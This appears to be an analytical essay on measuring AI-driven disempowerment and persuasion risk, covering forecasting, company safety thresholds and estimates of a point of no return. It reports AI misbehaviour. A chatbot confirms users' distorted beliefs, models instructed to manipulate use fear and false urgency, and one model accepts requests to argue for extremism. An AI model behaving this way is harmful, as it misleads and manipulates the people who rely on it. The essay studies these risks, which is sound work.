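AI companies can look for signs of lost judgement in their users' conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The study looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, users who let the AI decide what was right or wrong, and users who left personal decisions or actions to it, for example by sending AI-written romantic messages word for word. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

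Severe potential to distort reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about society and culture, but under 1% of those about software.

Most of these ratings concern potential harm. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had actually adopted a distorted belief, and most of those users expressed continued belief rather than regret. In 0.018%, they found signs that users had acted against their own values. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

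The ratings are also imprecise. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but a moderate case rated as severe counts as a match by that standard. The study counts conversations instead of people, so a small number of heavy users could account for many of the severe cases. People who rely on a chatbot in personal matters, such as writing break-up messages, may also still think independently about political questions, such as a tax.

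The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially from about June 2025. A shift towards riskier topics cannot fully explain this, because the rate also rose within those topics. But the kind of conversation that people rate may have changed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying, and 300 of the others are complaints about simple errors. If a better model eliminates those errors and the complaints about them, the worrying share rises from 5% to about 7%, even if people use the chatbot for personal matters just as they did before.

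### Feedback between models and opinions

Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to conversations in general. This could start a feedback loop. If a company trains its next model to win users' approval, the model will encourage users to defer to it, and users who get used to deferring may approve of it even more.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether approval-based training affects how often an AI encourages users to give up their judgement. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts, then picked the best using a preference model, which predicts which replies people will like. Picking replies this way did not substantially change the share that encouraged users to give up their judgement. Approval-based training may therefore do little to prevent such replies, but this test does not show that it makes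 them more common.

The evidence for a loop is clearer within single conversations. In most of the conversations that risked distorting the user's view of reality, the user looked for confirmation of a belief, Claude gave it, and the user built further claims on it. A loop across society would be slower, because opinions influenced by today's models would first have to enter the text used to train later ones. Researchers could look for it by asking successive models and a representative sample of people the same questions every year. It would be a warning sign if people moved towards the models' earlier answers and later models then moved further in the same direction, although news events could push both the same way.

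### Signs of improvement

A tracker that counts only harms cannot show whether a society is getting better at correcting its mistakes. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 33% of people who used chatbots for news asked them how reliable a source was. This use ranked high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press has little freedom, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. An equal share wanted chatbots to translate news, which lets people read evidence they otherwise could not. But more fact-checking could also mean that people are encountering more false claims, and a chatbot is not an independent check on its own answers.

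Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) proposes comparing how well AI persuades people of true claims with how well it persuades them of anything. The experiments on conspiracy theories by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues allow a rough comparison. GPT-4o without safeguards was about as good at raising belief in the theories as at lowering it, so accuracy gave it no obvious advantage, whereas GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote them. A company can therefore improve this indicator by changing which claims a model will argue for, but anyone who removes the safeguards can undo the improvement.

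Forethought also argues that good and bad reasoning can both reinforce themselves, because people with poor methods may not recognise better ones. Rival parties may find it easier to agree on a method before anyone knows which side its results will favour. A tracker could count how many of them commit in advance to taking the same AI analysis seriously, and how many still take it seriously after it goes against them.

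### Attempts at an index

Several researchers want to combine such measurements. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, mentioned a planned Gradual Disempowerment Index that would track how much agency people are losing. *AI for Human Agency*, a small pilot project, divides the loss into three questions: whether people can follow how decisions are made, whether they can decide without AI, and whether their decisions affect outcomes.

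Moon and Boudreaux offer the most exact approach. They study decisive coalitions, groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision, and track the size and membership of the smallest ones. On a hypothetical five-member board that decides by majority, the smallest decisive coalitions have three members, and there are ten of them. If AI systems take two of the seats, there are still ten, but only one is entirely human. If both systems run on the same model and always vote together, the systems and any one human can carry a decision, and the humans can outvote the systems only if all three agree.

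This method would detect a transfer of votes but could easily miss persuasion. If an AI adviser convinced three of the five original members before every meeting, each winning coalition would still be entirely human. Moon and Boudreaux include one less visible route, in which AI determines the options that people vote on. To detect either kind of influence, an observer would need to know what the board would have decided without the AI.

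Averaging several indicators into one index can hide a collapse in one of them. Suppose an index gives equal weight to seven indicators, each at 60 out of 100. If six rise to 65 and institutional response falls to 30, the index stays at 60. Publishing the separate scores would show the drop and let readers who disagree with the weights apply their own.

### What caused the fall in trust?

Even a well-measured decline may have nothing to do with AI. Trust in news fell to 37% worldwide in 2026, with declines in 29 of 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. That is the lowest level since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015. Use of chatbots for news rose over the same year, but trust may also have fallen because politicians turned their supporters against the press, or because people are getting their news from worse sources. The Reuters Institute (2026) reports that social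 media and video networks have overtaken television and news organisations' own sites and apps.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Trust falls most among people whose use of AI grows most | New chatbot users with similar people who don't use them |
| Party politics | Trust moves differently among supporters of different parties | Each party's supporters before and after a change of government |
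| Changes in media | Trust falls among people who switch to social video, even if they never use AI | People who switched with people who kept their old sources |

American data show how much party politics can affect trust in the media. In 2025, 28% of Americans trusted the mass media, including 8% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats (Axios, *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum*, 2025). A year later, the figures were 33%, 22% and 50% (Fischer, *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*, 2026). If Republicans make up three-tenths of adults, their 14-point rise accounts for about 4 points of the 5-point overall rise, which fits the conclusion in *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026) that Republicans were its main cause. AI is an unlikely explanation unless Republicans' use of it changed very differently from Democrats' within a year.

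Here too, the same year could look like a recovery or a decline depending on the survey question. Eddy (2026), in *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen*, found that trust rose among supporters of both parties when Pew asked about national and local news organisations. Vigers (2026), in *U.S. Media Freedom*, found that the share of Americans who said the media had a lot of freedom fell to a record low of 69%.

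Comparing countries makes it hard to separate the effect of AI on trust from the effect of changes in media. Trust fell especially sharply in the Philippines, Thailand and Peru, and much of the growth in chatbot use came from parts of Asia and Latin America. But the Reuters Institute notes that people in the regions with the most growth also rely more on platforms for news, so either cause would produce much the same pattern.

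Following the same individuals over time would help. Suppose trust falls from 40% to 33% among people who start using chatbots and from 40% to 35% among those who don't. Chatbot use then seems to explain 2 points of the users' 7-point drop. This estimate could be wrong, because people who take up chatbots tend to be unusually interested in news. The comparison would also miss any harm from AI-generated fakes that everyone sees, which would lower trust in both groups.

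In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues drew the attention of randomly chosen readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to AI-generated misinformation. Their trust in news, including the newspaper itself, fell by 0.1 SD. But their daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5% just afterwards, and five months later they were 1.1% more likely to have kept their subscriptions. The researchers suggest that a reliable source becomes more valuable when fakes are common. A survey of trust alone would have recorded the decline but missed the increase in use.

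## Writing forecast questions and setting warning thresholds

Forecasters can learn from a forecast only if they can later compare it with what happened. "AI will damage trust in the news by 2030" is too vague for this. In 2026, a worldwide survey found that trust in news had fallen while American surveys found that it had risen, so two forecasters who disagreed could both have claimed to be right. A forecast question therefore needs a fixed measure, a named source for the result, a date, and a rule for unclear cases.

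Scorers can then use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 15% scores 0.15², or about 0.02, if the event does not happen, and 0.85², or about 0.72, if it does. One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since unlikely events sometimes happen.

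*AI safety forecasting questions*, a 2023 list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, has good examples of both precise and loose wording. It defines a "leading lab" as one that has, in the last two years, done a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at the time. Progress on a test "stalls" if the best score improves by less than 2% in four years. But another question is whether a "major" English-language newspaper will run a front-page story on the economic impact of language models, and forecasters have to guess which newspapers are major.

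The list also sorts its most important questions by the kind of work they need. Some suit a forecasting tournament, while others need rough estimates, longer research or new data. Others may be impossible to settle, such as how much of the risk of a permanent AI takeover comes from the first training run ten times the size of GPT-4's. The question of whether persuasion has caused a point of no return belongs in this last category, because nobody can directly observe how much influence a group has lost.

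When no published source can settle a question, the list suggests a "resolution council", a panel that decides the answer by its own judgement. This makes more questions usable, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the event. Publishing the members' names and their rules before forecasting starts reduces that problem.

### A question that lost its source

Metaculus, a forecasting website, asked whether, by 31 December 2025, OpenAI would report an AI system with a persuasion score of High or above "pre-mitigation", meaning before the company adds safeguards. The forecast was 15%. The question specified a measure, a source and a date, but it depended on a scale that OpenAI could change or abandon.

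The scale came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which ranked models by the kind of human persuasion they could match:

| Level | Comparable human persuasion |
|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article |
| Medium | An opinion piece from a reputable news source, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Strong enough to get almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

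OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below after safeguards, and could continue developing one only if it scored High or below. OpenAI described these thresholds as speculative. Their definitions contain no numbers, and outside experiments could not easily have supplied them. The AI that beat champion debaters was about 2.7 times as persuasive as a random layperson, which puts it above Medium. But nobody knows how many points a country-wide change agent would move a stranger in a 14-minute chat, and such a person's influence probably depends heavily on fame, allies and airtime.

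On 15 April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the earlier version and dropped persuasion. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent models had already reached Medium in that category. The new framework tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", citing its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It also argued that many persuasion risks need solutions across society. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead rely on terms of service that restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations.

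OpenAI's definition of severe harm is a poor fit for a persuasion-driven point of no return. If a country could no longer correct its AI policy, this would not count as severe harm until the deaths or financial losses followed, and by then it would be too late to prevent them.

Read literally, the Metaculus question should resolve No, because OpenAI's models had reached only Medium when the category ended and the company had no persuasion score to report under the new framework. A forecaster who said 15% would get a Brier score of 0.02, and one who said 60% would get 0.36, even if the second had been right about how persuasive models would become. A website could also reasonably annul such a question, but no one would learn from either outcome whether a model reached High.

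The 15% was ambiguous from the start because it combined the chance that a model would reach High with the chance that OpenAI would still be publishing scores. One forecaster might have put those chances at 30% and 50%, and another at 16% and 95%. Both would have answered 15%, though their estimates of the first chance differed by almost a factor of two.

Besides dropping the persuasion category, OpenAI's 2025 framework removed the Low and Medium levels from every category because OpenAI had not been using them in practice. Either change could have made a forecast question impossible to resolve. OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with each major release, but those findings could not settle a question about a category it had stopped tracking.

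Forecasters who want to know how persuasive AI will be should therefore ask about a result that outsiders can measure, and ask separately whether a company will keep a risk category. To predict a company's decisions, they should use the company's own scale. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that it needed stronger safeguards, so a forecast question about that threshold would have had a clear answer.

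Even so, it would have needed to specify which version of the framework applied. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August after Astra came close to the cybersecurity threshold. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) adds that the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards and prepared the new version. A model's persuasive ability could not trigger a similar response, because OpenAI had no persuasion threshold.

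### Official thresholds in 2026

A warning threshold is a measured level, fixed in advance, that triggers a stated response. No current official policy on manipulation fully meets this definition, because none gives a number.

| Policy | Measure | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | None fixed | None fixed | Mainly monitoring after release |
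| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), April 2026 | Changes in beliefs and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts" | Systematic, substantial changes that could reasonably lead to additional severe harm | Safeguards, a written safety case and internal approval before external release, plus protection against theft of the model |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The developer's own assessment of harmful manipulation | A risk the developer's own framework treats as unacceptable | More safeguards, or no release |
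| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Harm from subliminal techniques or from exploiting people's vulnerabilities | The practice causes, or is likely to cause, "significant harm" | Prohibition |

OpenAI wrote its May 2026 policy to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The policy again lists manipulation as a risk, including influence operations and election interference. It sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for weapons such as biological ones, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals with many of these risks better than testing before release. Monitoring can show how people use a model in practice, which an experiment cannot. But a company needs to decide in advance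 how much misuse would make it restrict the model, and the policy sets no such threshold.

Google DeepMind introduced its manipulation level in September 2025, in the third version of its framework, and also labels the level exploratory. The framework sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Crossing the alert threshold leads to a closer assessment and a response plan. The plan may include changing the threshold if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. A change is sensible if the first threshold was badly chosen, but outsiders who don't know the number cannot tell whether the company is fixing a mistake or loosening its standard. The April 2026 update added a lower tier of warnings for weapons and for AI systems that escape human control,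 but not for manipulation.

Google DeepMind recommends fairly modest protection against theft, reasoning that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Slow harm usually leaves more time to respond, but if the harm is that people become worse at recognising problems, society's defence weakens as the harm grows.

Akbulut and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and voluntary code both define harmful manipulation mainly by the harm it leads to. They argue that developers should also measure manipulative behaviour before release, because developers can observe what a model does at that stage but can't ethically cause participants significant harm.

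### Ability and willingness

The best-documented developer test is of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the model was more effective than material written without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models, and that it had not reached the alert threshold. Google has not published the threshold, so readers can't tell how close the model came.

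Akbulut and colleagues published fuller results in March 2026, from nine experiments on public policy, investments and food supplements in Britain, the United States and India. One group read one-sided arguments on cards. A second talked to a model with a hidden aim and instructions not to deceive them. A third talked to a model with the same kind of aim and explicit instructions to manipulate them. Participants then had chances to act, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

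When the model was explicitly instructed to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies in the policy conversations contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, compared with 8.8% without those instructions. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's opinions or behaviour on policy. In the investment experiments, the explicitly manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already held. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of opinion, but they may not have caused it, since the model may have used them when people were already resisting.

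On policy, an alarm based on how often a model manipulates would therefore have given very different readings for the two versions, while one based on changed opinions would have given similar readings. Developers need both measures because attempts to manipulate are objectionable even when they fail, and a model that rarely manipulates may still be highly persuasive.

The measured effect also depends on the comparison material. Akbulut and colleagues report each result as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a change after talking to the AI with the odds after reading the cards. Suppose the AI changes the minds of 30% of the people who talk to it. If the cards change 20%, the ratio is (0.30/0.70)/(0.20/0.80), or 1.7. If better cards change 28%, the ratio is only 1.1, although the AI is as persuasive as before. This may have happened with the supplements, where the cards were unusually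 effective and the AI seemed weakest. Participants in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a threshold that works in one country may not work in another.

Another form of willingness is whether a model agrees to argue for something harmful at all. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to persuade people on topics such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro accepted almost any request without tricks to get round its safeguards. This doesn't contradict Google's own finding that Gemini 3 Pro stayed below its alert threshold, because a model can be willing to argue for extremism without being unusually good at it. But a reader who saw only Google's finding could easily have missed the problem. *Protecting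 people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) explains that Google tests safeguards on topics like terrorism separately.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Suppose a regulator tests 100 models. Ninety are safe, with a true effect of 13 points on a 0–100 opinion scale, and ten are dangerous, with a true effect of 17. Each experiment has a standard error of 1.5 points, and the regulator acts if the measured effect is 15 or more. By chance, about 9% of the safe models will score above the threshold and about 9% of the dangerous ones will score below it. The regulator should expect about eight false alarms and nine correct ones, so almost half the alarms will be false even though each test is right 91% of the time.

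Raising the threshold to 16 cuts the expected false alarms to two, but the regulator misses two or three of the ten dangerous models instead of one. The better threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does. If missing a dangerous model is as harmful as a false alarm, 16 is better. If it is 20 times as harmful, the expected harm equals that of 26 false alarms at a threshold of 15 and 53 at 16, so 15 is better.

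Using four times as many participants would halve the standard error and make both errors rare at 15 points. But larger samples would not help if the regulator had chosen issues on which people are unusually easy to persuade, which would raise every model's measured effect. The threshold also has to leave time to act. If the effect could grow by 5 points a year, about the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o, and models are tested every six months, the threshold should be at least 2.5 points below the level the regulator wants to avoid.

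Even a perfect measurement of the effect can trigger the wrong warning. Both models and the exposure figures in the table below are invented, but the 14% comes from the experiments with debaters, where that share of AI's effect remained 5 to 10 months later.

| | Specialist debating bot | Popular assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one conversation | 16 points | 4 points |
| Share remaining months later | 14% | 14% |
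| Share of adults who have the conversation | 0.2% | 30% |
| Lasting shift in average opinion | 0.004 points | 0.17 points |

A threshold of 15 points for the effect of a conversation would flag the bot but miss the assistant, even though the assistant moves average opinion almost 40 times as far. A threshold of 0.1 points for the lasting shift in average opinion would flag the assistant and miss the bot. The lasting shift depends on effect, persistence and exposure, so an increase in any of them can push it past the threshold.

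The combined threshold can't replace testing before release, because nobody knows at that point how many people will use a model or how long its effects will last. A developer could measure the effect of one conversation before release as an early warning, then measure exposure within weeks of release and persistence over the following months. It would also need a separate alarm for attempts to persuade people with unusual power, because winning over a few ministers could block a safety law without changing average opinion.

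### Three questions written out in full

The questions below use real institutions and published designs, but the cut-offs are proposals. The first concerns capability.

> Will AI move opinions by at least 16 points in a text conversation? The question resolves using the first experiment that starts on or after 1 January 2028, publishes its results by 31 December 2028, and repeats the design of Hackenburg and colleagues' first study of political attitudes. The experiment must use the same ten British proposals, except any that have become law, and have the AI argue for the same sides. It must randomly assign at least 1,000 British adults to an AI persuader or a neutral chat. The researchers must publish their analysis plan beforehand and name one publicly available model as the main test. The question resolves Yes if that model's estimated effect is at least 16.0 points on the average of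 the three original 0–100 ratings. If fewer than seven proposals remain, or no such experiment appears, the question is annulled.

The original effect was about 13 points. If the main trend in the *Levers* study holds, adding another 3 points would take about 77 times as much training compute, so if the question resolves Yes by 2028, better training methods probably contributed alongside more compute. Naming one model in advance prevents researchers from testing ten and reporting only the luckiest result. The greatest risk is that nobody runs the experiment, so whoever commissions the forecast should also pay for it.

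The second question is about everyday use.

> Will covert persuasion by an everyday AI assistant still move average opinion by at least 0.10 standard deviations four weeks after it stops? Only randomised field experiments with results published by 31 December 2029 count. At least 3,000 adults must agree to take part knowing they may see persuasive material, and must use the assistant for their own purposes for at least eight weeks without being paid to use it. One group's assistant must be secretly instructed to argue for one side of a public policy. The effect must be averaged over everyone in that group, including people who never discuss the policy. The question resolves Yes if the estimate is at least 0.10 and its 95% interval excludes zero. If several experiments qualify, the one with the most participants is used. If more than 30% of participants miss the final survey, three statisticians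 named when the question opens will decide by majority whether dropout could explain the result, and the question will be annulled if they decide it could. The question will also be annulled if no experiment qualifies.

The cut-off is about three times the effect that Velez and colleagues found at the end of their eight-week experiment. The estimate includes people the argument never reached and is measured a month after the persuasion stops, so it already accounts for exposure and persistence as well as the size of the effect.

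No published series measures how well a society corrects its mistakes, so the question about society-wide change needs a council.

> Will the British government become much worse at correcting documented problems? By 30 June 2027, a council of five named people will publish rules for deciding whether the government has corrected a problem within two years of a report by the National Audit Office, which examines public spending. The council will apply the rules to 100 randomly chosen problems from reports published in 2024, and later to 100 from reports published in 2028. It will decide each case by majority vote and publish its reasons by 30 June 2031. The question resolves Yes if the share corrected is at least 20 percentage points lower for 2028 than for 2024. If either year has fewer than 100 problems, the council will use all of them, or annul the question if there are fewer than 60.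 But if the government has abolished the office or stopped it from publishing, the question resolves Yes.

If the true share is 60% in both years, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to produce a 20-point fall. The last rule differs from those in the other two questions because we can learn little about persuasion from a missing experiment, whereas a government that silences its auditor has become harder to correct. Annulling the question would discard the outcome it was meant to detect.

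The first question could still resolve Yes because of budget cuts or a war. If it resolves Yes, the council should therefore answer a companion question: would the fall have been less than half as large without AI persuasion? This requires judging what would have happened otherwise, and forecasters should expect the five council members to disagree.

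## Estimating the probability of a persuasion-driven point of no return

The best-known estimates about the danger of AI persuasion come from Beth Barnes and Daniel Kokotajlo. Barnes estimated how likely certain kinds of persuasive AI were to become possible early enough to matter, and Kokotajlo estimated how likely persuasion was to be a more important problem than AI alignment. Neither estimated the probability of a point of no return, so a forecaster has to build it from other quantities, most of which nobody has measured.

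### What Barnes and Kokotajlo estimated

Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion*, which draws heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas, defines three kinds of system by their effect on about half of their users.

| System | What happens to about half of its users | Barnes's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuasion | After talking to an AI avatar for as long as they like, they trust it more than other sources for at least a few days, despite a warning that it might lie and show them fake videos | 15% |
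| Companion | After some months, they have an emotional bond with an AI persona made for them. It influences their opinions as much as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner would, and its operator fully controls which opinions it conveys | 30% |
| Assistant | They turn to it for advice, expect it to be more reliable than their friends on questions they can't check, let it filter their information, and become locked in to the product | 30% |

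Barnes called these percentages "very made-up numbers". Each is the probability that the system becomes technically possible, with about $100 million of work beyond general progress in AI, at least a year before AI is capable of long-horizon strategic planning. Barnes roughly meant planning across many kinds of activity over months, as a chief executive does. The percentages don't account for whether anyone would build the system, how many people would use it, or whether society could recover. Adding them would be a mistake, because progress towards one system would also help with the others.

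Barnes also judged the threat from persuasion to be "maybe 10x smaller" than standard alignment failure. The essay gives no probability for alignment failure, so the figure for persuasion depends on the reader's own estimate. An estimate of 10% for alignment failure would imply 1% for persuasion, and 50% would imply 5%. Barnes suggested another way of dividing up the risk, in which persuasion across society plays a significant part in a quarter of the scenarios that resemble alignment failure. If those scenarios have a 10% probability, that gives 2.5%. The 1% is lower because it counts only the part of the persuasion problem that is separate from alignment.

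The essay mentions a "point of no return". Barnes thought that once sufficiently persuasive systems were widespread, the people who controlled them could probably take over any attempt to make AI truthful. But if most people had already adopted trustworthy assistants that filtered out manipulation, those assistants could protect them. The outcome would depend on which kind of AI spread first, and Barnes did not estimate the probability of either doing so.

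Kokotajlo's figure comes from *Persuasion Tools*, which gives 5% credence to persuasion being "the new Cause X", an overlooked problem that matters even more than AI alignment. This is a judgement about priorities. Two people could agree that persuasion has a 10% chance of causing a point of no return and still disagree about Cause X, because one thinks research could halve the risk and the other doubts, as Kokotajlo did, that anyone can do much about it. His 5% should also rise if alignment turns out to be easy, even if persuasion is no more dangerous.

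### Which parts of Barnes's definitions have come true

Researchers have tested the companion most directly. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of an AI model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Those with the warmer versions reported feeling 6 points sadder on a 0–100 scale when conversations ended. At the end of the month, 44% of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI.

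That is close to Barnes's half, but people can say goodbye just to be polite. In a separate group that had talked to the AI only once, the odds of saying goodbye were half as high, which corresponds to about 28% of people. The 23% of participants who came to want the AI more while liking it less may be a better sign of a bond. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as a signal of dependency. On average, people still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend.

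There is less evidence that a companion can control someone's opinions. After a month, belief that AI is really conscious was 5 points higher among people who used the warmer versions than among those who used the colder ones. The researchers had steered the warmer versions to express emotions and claim personal experiences, so this belief probably changed as a side effect. The experiment did not test whether an operator could change users' views on an unrelated subject, such as a tax, which would take a deliberate effort.

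Before the experiment began, a third of the British participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. In Barnes's pessimistic scenario for about 2026, 30% of young single people regularly talked to an AI companion. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Barnes's covers only young single people, and younger people in the British sample used AI this way more than older ones.

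AI already meets part of Barnes's definition of the assistant, which has to seem more reliable than a person's friends. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. The human advisers were strangers, so the study didn't test whether people prefer an AI's advice to a friend's.

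Barnes assumed that the assistant would be tailored to its user, but tailoring may not be necessary. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed relationship problems with an AI on five consecutive days. How close they felt to it and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them. The evidence that users would be locked in to one assistant is weaker. In the eight-week field experiment on basic income, people moved to a new assistant with a summary of their preferences written by the old one, so switching may be easier than Barnes expected.

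Highly competent persuasion is the furthest from being fully tested. AI has beaten champion debaters, but it moved opinions by about 13 points, which is very different from becoming someone's most trusted source. People's opinions also shifted only half as much when they could read a chatbot's persuasive instructions, so a warning like the one in Barnes's definition might protect many people. But those were short text chats, without an avatar or fake videos.

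Barnes also explained that persuasion might not need to last, because people could trust an AI above other sources for a few days and go back to it before the trust wears off. Follow-up surveys after a single conversation can't rule this out, because they measure how the effect fades without further contact with the AI.

None of this settles whether Barnes's probabilities were too high or too low. A system could meet a definition but arrive too late to count, because it came less than a year before long-horizon planning. And even if no such system is on the market, $100 million might have been enough to produce one.

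### A chain of conditional probabilities

A capability leads to a point of no return only if several other things happen. A forecaster can estimate each of them on the assumption that the earlier ones have already happened, and then multiply. Suppose the forecast is that, by January 2035, AI persuasion will have cost the people who set a country's AI policy at least 80% of the influence they had over it in January 2027, and that they will not recover it within two years. The probability is

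P(capability) × P(use | capability) × P(effect | capability and use) × P(loss | capability, use and effect),

where the vertical bar means "given". The table shows two illustrative sets of values.

| Step | Question | Cautious forecaster | Worried forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can AI change opinions more than skilled humans can, in a form that people will use? | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Use at scale | Does somebody use it on a large share of the population for years? | 0.3 | 0.6 |
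| Effect beyond defences | Does it still change opinion after rival persuasion, corrections and people's own resistance? | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Loss of the power to correct | Do policymakers lose 80% of their influence and fail to recover it? | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All four | | 0.5% | 6.8% |

The worried forecaster's estimate is nearly 13 times the cautious one's, although the two almost agree about capability. They differ by a factor of 2 on use, 2 on defences and 3 on recovery. The best experiments, such as those by Hackenburg and colleagues, provide evidence mainly about capability. Even if experiments proved that capability beyond doubt, the cautious estimate would rise only from 0.54% to 0.6%.

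Most forecasters would find it hard to defend any of the last three values to within a factor of 2. Reporting "6.8%" therefore gives a false impression of precision, and it would be more honest to report a range of 1% to 20%.

### Dependence between the steps

The most common mistake with such a chain is to estimate each step without conditioning on the earlier steps. Suppose the cautious forecaster doesn't know whether the country has strong or weak institutions and thinks each equally likely. The last three probabilities would be 0.5, 0.35 and 0.18 with weak institutions, and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02 with strong ones. Their averages are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, as in the table.

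The chain gives 2.8% for the weak country and about 0.01% for the strong one. The average of those is 1.4%, well over twice the 0.5% in the table, which is too low because it uses the average value for each later step. If somebody does manage to use persuasive AI on most of the population for years, the country probably has weak institutions, so the forecaster should raise the remaining probabilities. The correct values are 0.3 for use, 0.3 for effect and about 0.18 for loss.

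Success at one step can also make a later one less likely. A campaign that reaches most of a country is easier to detect than a small one, and in the field experiment users noticed even a restrained attempt. If large-scale use provoked a ban or a public backlash, its effects would be less likely to get past defences.

Adding steps creates a similar problem. If a forecaster assigns every step a probability of 0.7, four steps give a total probability of 24% and eight give 6%, even if the eight steps describe the same events in more detail. When a forecaster splits a path into more steps, most of the conditional probabilities should be closer to 1.

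Finally, the chain covers only one path, in which AI persuasion is used on a large share of the population. An AI system that influenced a handful of ministers could do as much damage. Multiplying the four numbers leaves that possibility out, so the resulting probability is too low.

### Three routes

It is therefore better to estimate the routes separately. The chain in the table best fits the mass-opinion route, in which AI changes the views of millions of people, who then elect or tolerate a government that will not control AI. Exposure, persistence and rival persuasion all limit this route, and regular elections give the public repeated chances to change its mind. Barnes thought the main limit on persuasion was personalised time, since friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do. This makes AI companions and assistants more plausible causes of lasting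 mass persuasion than campaign texts.

The companies that supply AI could also matter more than the campaigns that use it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could tilt a contest by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides had equal access to those models. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer opponents.

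Entrenched ideologies are a separate route to a point of no return because they can become dangerous without gaining many new supporters. *Persuasion Tools* compares ideologies to species in an ecosystem. Kokotajlo expected ideological movements to use persuasion tools on their own followers, to protect them from rival ideas, as well as on outsiders. Since the largest movements would have the best tools, the world could end up with fewer and stronger ideologies. In the comments, he added that believers would probably use the tools on themselves to become more faithful.

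Barnes focused on how reliably people pass ideas on. Suppose 70% of the children in a movement grow up to share its ideology. If nobody who leaves comes back, 34% of the original families' descendants still share it after three generations. If AI tutors and companions raised the retention rate from 70% to 95% per generation, 86% would still share it. An ideology that kept its followers this well could survive even if it made them worse off or contradicted the facts.

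There is little evidence for this route. According to Barnes, only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, so political identity was already stable before people had capable chatbots. AI therefore has little room to reduce switching between parties, though it could still make each party's supporters more extreme or less willing to compromise. Conversations with AI have weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, which suggests that AI can also loosen convictions.

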